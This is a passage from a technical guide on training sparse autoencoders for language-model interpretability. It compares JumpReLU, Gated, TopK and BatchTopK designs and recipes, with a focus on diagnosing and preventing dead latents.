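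The rest of the recipe may also help. For their JumpReLU SAEs, the team:

- started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two change separately;
- kept every decoder direction at length one;
- subtracted the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding, which had either no effect or a small benefit for performance;
- used a learning rate of 0.00007, rising from a tenth of that over the first 1,000 steps;
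- raised $\lambda$ from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, or about 41 million tokens;
- trained on 8 billion tokens, with no resampling and no auxiliary loss.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

DeepMind trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and plotted how many latents were dead under the one-in-10-million rule. JumpReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs with AuxK, consistently had few dead latents, though the text gives no figure. Gated SAEs with the original loss had around 40% dead latents at layer 20 (about 52,000), even though they were the only ones trained with resampling.

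This result shows that the initialisation and warm-up are not enough. The original Gated SAEs had the transposed encoder, the same low learning rate and the gradual rise in $\lambda$, but those latents still died. They differed from JumpReLU SAEs mainly in the loss and the resampling. The failure also shows that a good result in one model may not hold in another. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, 27 of 33 Gated runs had kept over 90% of their latents alive. The two papers count dead latents differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

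A second version of the Gated SAE did solve the problem. It needed no resampling to avoid dead latents, and it reconstructed about as well as the original at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues made three changes for this version:

| | Original Gated loss | Modified Gated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty on the gate | L1 | RI-L1 |
| Decoder in the auxiliary loss | frozen | trained |
| Length of decoder directions | fixed at 1 | free, starting at 0.1 |

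DeepMind made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which of them kept the latents alive. Leaving the decoder lengths free follows naturally from using RI-L1, but training the decoder through the auxiliary loss is a separate choice, and it had made reconstruction worse on a one-layer model in the earlier paper. When fixing an existing Gated SAE, it is therefore safer to copy all three changes than only the penalty.

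### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind then used JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma Scope, a public collection covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity separately. Lieberum and colleagues kept almost all of the JumpReLU recipe, including the starting threshold, the bandwidth, the learning rate and the 10,000-step rise in $\lambda$. They mainly changed the amount of training data, using 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 latents, 16 billion for those with about a million, and 8 billion for the rest.

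The report doesn't state what fraction of latents are dead in any of these SAEs. It shows how often latents fire in six SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288. The frequencies were measured on 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most latents fire less often as the SAE gets wider, but a cluster of very frequent latents remains.

The frequency drops largely because all six SAEs have an L0 of about 50, so the wider ones spread about the same number of activations over more latents. The average latent fires on one token in 330 at the smallest width and one in 10,500 at the largest, where it would still fire nearly 2,000 times in the sample. The drop therefore isn't evidence of widespread death, though it doesn't rule it out. The widest SAEs most need checking, because they had far fewer training tokens per latent, about 15,000 at a width of 524,288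 compared with 244,000 at 16,384.

Since the weights are public, anyone can count the dead latents. The released SAEs take raw activations, because DeepMind built the rescaling and the bias subtraction into the encoder after training. Someone who rescales the activations again, as the training code did, will get the wrong scores and may count live latents as dead. Leaving out special tokens also matters, because the SAEs weren't trained on them.

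Google DeepMind (2025) released the successor on December 19, 2025, with SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, the starting point was the same, but the team made four changes to training that could affect how often latents fire:

- **A target for L0.** The penalty now grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a chosen target. When L0 is below the target, the penalty lowers thresholds instead of raising them, so latents with scores just below their thresholds can start firing again.
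- **A penalty on very frequent latents.** This is the kind of change that the JumpReLU paper had suggested. An aggressive version removed all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
- **A longer warm-up.** The sparsity coefficient rises over 50,000 steps rather than 10,000, or about 205 million tokens. Latents have five times as long to learn something useful before the full penalty applies.
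- **Matryoshka training.** The loss also asks smaller sets of latents, taken from the start of the dictionary, to reconstruct the activations by themselves. Early latents end up firing more often than later ones, so a check for dead latents should cover the whole dictionary and not just its first few thousand entries.

It is unclear whether any of these changes reduced the number of dead latents, since McDougall and colleagues give no dead fraction either. They plot firing frequencies for residual-stream SAEs on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but by model size and layer rather than by width. Dead latents need to be counted separately in the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, because the team started these from the base models' SAEs and then trained them further on conversations. Latents that were dead on ordinary text may have stayed dead, and some that were alive may rarely fire in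 a chat.

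## Training BatchTopK autoencoders, and what to change when latents still die

A TopK SAE allows L0 to be set directly, but it gives every token the same number of latents, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the SAE ranks the scores of all latents on all tokens together, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The average token still gets $k$ latents, but in one SAE some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80.

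### How a batch shares out its activations

The loss has no sparsity term. For a batch $X$ with reconstruction $\hat{X}$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|X-\hat{X}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the AuxK loss, taken over unchanged from TopK SAEs, and $\alpha$ is its small coefficient.

Bussmann and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 tokens. With $k$ = 32 and a width of 12,288, each batch produces about 50 million scores, of which the SAE keeps 131,072. That is an average of about 10.7 activations per latent, or 5.3 at their largest width of 24,576, but a latent can get none. A latent that fires on every token takes 4,096 activations, as many as 384 average latents, and 32 such latents would take all 131,072. Only AuxK can directly help a latent that gets none.

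It isn't obvious whether BatchTopK kills more latents than TopK. On a token where many latents score highly, BatchTopK may let the 50th-ranked latent fire, while TopK with $k$ = 32 would silence it. On a token where all the scores are low, the 20th-ranked latent would fire under TopK but might not under BatchTopK.

Bussmann and colleagues don't report the fraction of dead latents or a run without AuxK, so their results can't show which effect is larger or how much AuxK contributes. They also don't state how long a latent must stay inactive before AuxK treats it as dead, a setting worth checking before reusing their public training code. Gao and colleagues set this threshold at 10 million tokens, which would be about 2,400 of these batches, or 1% of the billion-token training run.

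### The threshold used after training

Once training is over, Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence on the rest of the batch by replacing batch selection with a single threshold for all latents:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij}>0\}\bigr].$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. Once $\theta$ is set, a latent fires only if its activation exceeds $\theta$.

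This step could stop some latents from firing, although this is inferred from the formula and not measured in the paper. Suppose the smallest surviving activation is 0.8 in some batches, 1.0 in others and 1.2 in the rest, with an average of 1.0. A latent whose score never exceeds 0.9 fires only in the first group. It receives gradients and counts as alive throughout training, but it never fires once the threshold is fixed at that average.

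With 4,096 well-shuffled tokens per batch, the cut-off probably varies little and few latents should be affected. The risk is higher with small batches or batches drawn from only a few documents. One way to check is to count the dead latents twice on the same held-out tokens, once with batch selection and once with $\theta$. If the second count is much higher, a separate threshold for each latent, as in *MetaSAEs*, may solve the problem without retraining.

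### Comparisons that train the designs alike

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs and four other designs on the same data in the same order. They used one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six L0 targets from 20 to 640. These runs would be ideal for comparing dead latents, but the paper doesn't report what fraction of latents stayed alive for any design, width or L0. It mentions only that the transposed initialisation was important for avoiding dead latents.

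The missing figures matter because dead latents can affect the benchmark's scores. Its automated interpretability test samples 1,000 latents that are not dead, so an SAE can score well on it even if most of its latents are dead.

Dead latents also seem to have distorted an early result on feature absorption. Absorption happens when a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, stops firing on certain words because more specific latents cover them. In the online post that launched *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in newer designs. After they switched to Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. Karvonen and colleagues believe that a high percentage of dead latents had made the first results look good. That is plausible, since absorption generally gets worse with width, and an SAE with many dead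 latents behaves like a narrower one.

The same post describes measuring how often each latent fires. In the later version, the sparsity evaluation uses 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens. If firings are independent, a latent that fires once per million tokens has a 98% chance of firing at least once in a sample that large. Anyone comparing SAEs on this benchmark can and should therefore compute their alive fractions too.

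Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report dead latents in SAEs trained on artificial data. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs, even with AuxK, and rose more in Matryoshka SAEs, which also used BatchTopK. Using a separate AuxK loss for each smaller set of latents in the Matryoshka SAEs left fewer latents dead, but still left some.

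An average sample contains 34 active features, so an SAE with an L0 of 15 activates fewer than half the latents it would need to represent them all. The average latent also activates only 3.75 times in a batch of 1,024 samples, compared with 11.25 times at an L0 of 45. Either could explain the dead latents, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Having too many latents is an unlikely cause, because the data contain four times as many features as the SAE has latents.

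The result at low L0 on artificial data is a good reason to check a sparse BatchTopK SAE for dead latents, but it doesn't predict how many will die in one trained on a language model. Every feature in the artificial data is a single direction by construction, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they are correlated. The data also include only a small constant offset, of length 0.5 against an average activation length of 28, so they are a poor test of deaths caused by a large mean.

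### What to change first

The right remedy depends on when the latents die and what else goes wrong:

| Symptom | Change to try first |
|---|---|
| Many latents are silent before training, while a few fire on almost every token | Centre the activations |
| A BatchTopK SAE loses latents only at low $k$ | Raise $k$, after checking that AuxK is working |
| BatchTopK latents fall silent when $\theta$ replaces batch selection | Give each latent its own threshold |
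| A JumpReLU SAE has many dead latents | Change the starting threshold, decoder length and encoder biases, then add AuxK |
| A Gated SAE has many dead latents despite resampling | Use DeepMind's modified loss, or a smaller width |
| Reconstruction collapses when a resampled SAE starts learning thresholds | Reset the thresholds of resampled latents |

The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others. For example, Simon and colleagues tested centring on many models, while the advice on BatchTopK thresholds is based on the reasoning above.

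### Starting values and extra losses for JumpReLU

DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without an extra loss term, but DeepMind trained them on billions of tokens. In January 2025, Anthropic published a different JumpReLU recipe with two steps aimed at reducing dead latents.

In the first step, the team uses data to set each latent's encoder bias before training, so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the inputs, where $m$ is the width. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, and training reduces that number. At a width of 131,072, each latent starts by firing on 7.6% of inputs, or about 2,500 times in Anthropic's batches of 32,768, so every latent gets plenty of gradient at the start. This should also prevent the initial deaths that a large mean causes, because each bias is fitted to that latent's actual scores and so offsets the constant that the mean adds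 to them.

The second step adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire, called the pre-act loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i-z_i)\,\|d_i\|, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}.$$

A firing latent has an activation above its threshold, so it adds nothing to the pre-act loss. The loss acts on every silent latent, whether or not firing would help, while AuxK acts only on latents flagged as dead. The coefficient has to be tiny because almost all latents are silent on any one input.

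In this formula, $z_i$ is the activation after thresholding, which is zero for a silent latent. If implemented as written, the loss lowers that latent's threshold and shortens its decoder direction, but gives its encoder no gradient. The name suggests that Anthropic may have meant the pre-activation, in which case the loss would also raise the latent's score.

The recipe also raises the sparsity coefficient gradually throughout training, so it reaches its full value only at the end. Anthropic described the pre-act loss as extremely helpful and considered the bias step important, but did not report the fraction of latents that died and had not extensively tested the choices separately.

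Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a version of this recipe and called JumpReLU "quite finicky". With the starting threshold and decoder length both at 0.1, around 200 of 4,096 latents (5%) were dead on the artificial data. They saw similar numbers on GPT-2 small. Raising both values to 0.5 greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

This only partly tests Anthropic's recipe. The bias step can't work at a width of 4,096, because each latent would have to fire on more than 100% of inputs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the biases at zero. Their original starting values may also differ from Anthropic's. The January note defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and starts it at 0.1, which would make the threshold itself about 1.1. Its formula for the decoder weights gives a starting length of about 0.58, not 0.1. If the note is read literally, the change to 0.5 moved both the threshold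 and the decoder length closer to Anthropic's recipe.

Replacing the pre-act loss with AuxK reduced deaths further and gave a modestly better SAE at every L0 tested. In this version, the AuxK loss gets weaker when fewer than 384 latents are dead. With 50 dead, it has 13% of its full strength, so the last few may recover slowly.

For a JumpReLU SAE with a few thousand latents, 0.5 is therefore a reasonable starting point for both values. For one with well over 10,000 latents, it makes more sense to set the biases from data and try AuxK next. Copying thresholds or decoder lengths from one recipe to another requires checking how each recipe scales the activations. Anthropic scales them to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is their dimension, while DeepMind scales them to a mean squared length of one.

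### Thresholds and width in Gated SAEs

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the gate so that a latent can fire with either a positive or a negative activation. A latent is inactive only when its score falls in a learned zone around zero. A latent whose score is always well below zero would be dead in an ordinary Gated SAE but can fire in this one.

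On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, at a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 64, 73.7% of latents were dead in the ordinary Gated SAE and 0.8% in the sign-aware one. Both used resampling. The starting distance from zero to the edge of the silent zone made a large difference:

| Starting distance | Dead latents |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.0 | 7.8% |

Resampling normally gives a dead latent new weights but keeps its old thresholds, which may not suit the new scores. Wieciech and colleagues therefore tried resetting the thresholds too. On Pythia-1B, the dead fraction was 0.8% with or without this reset.

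The resets did help prevent reconstruction from collapsing on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, which often happened within a few steps of the thresholds starting to learn. All 12 new runs without resets collapsed, while all 48 full-length runs with resets at half the width stayed stable. At full width, none of the 16 shorter runs with resets collapsed, but four got worse. The team did not test every combination of width, starting value and resetting, and the other five sites were stable without resets. Resetting thresholds is therefore a sensible precaution when an SAE combines resampling with learned thresholds, but there is no evidence that it reduces dead latents.

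The stable runs on SmolLM3-3B started at 0.001, the same value that left 27% of latents dead on Pythia-1B, so a good starting value at one site may not work well at another.

Width is worth checking before changing the design. The paper's main comparison is between a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents and an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768, and the sign-aware SAE's dead fraction is 35 to 82 percentage points lower at all six sites. At equal widths the advantage is smaller. On the residual stream, it is 2 points for Pythia-1B, and for SmolLM3-3B the sign-aware SAE's dead fraction is 10 points higher.

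In the same figures, doubling the width did little for the ordinary Gated SAE. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, it had about 8,600 live latents at either width. On both residual streams, the narrower SAE had at least as many live latents as the wider one. When doubling the width adds no live latents, it only adds computation. However, each run was short, at about 58 million activations, so longer training might have made better use of the larger dictionaries.

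The sign-aware design leaves fewer latents dead, but it also makes latents harder to interpret because many live ones cover two unrelated things. Wieciech and colleagues had two language models judge whether the positive and negative sides of a latent were opposites, such as high and low pressure. The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found only two clear opposites. In 64% of cases the two sides were unrelated, about the same as for random pairs of latents.

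### Choosing among the three designs

BatchTopK with AuxK is the easiest method to start with, especially on a limited training budget. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK preserved the language model's performance best, followed by JumpReLU and then Gated. The gaps mostly closed at L0 values between 100 and 500. But BatchTopK depends on an auxiliary loss that Bussmann and colleagues never tested separately, and it uses one threshold for every latent after training.

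JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and needs no batch selection, but it is more sensitive to its starting values. Its L0 also depends on a penalty coefficient, so reaching a target L0 usually means training several SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this with a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training. With L0 matched this way, JumpReLU and BatchTopK identified the true features almost equally well at L0 values of 20 and 25. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at every L0 tested, but preserved the language model's performance better only at an L0 of 16. Their JumpReLU SAEs had trained on a billion tokens, an eighth of what DeepMind used, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

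There is less reason to choose a Gated SAE for a new project, because it also needs a tuned penalty coefficient and its original loss left many latents dead in tests by DeepMind and by Wieciech and colleagues. For anyone who needs this design, for example to extend existing work, DeepMind's modified loss is the better starting point.
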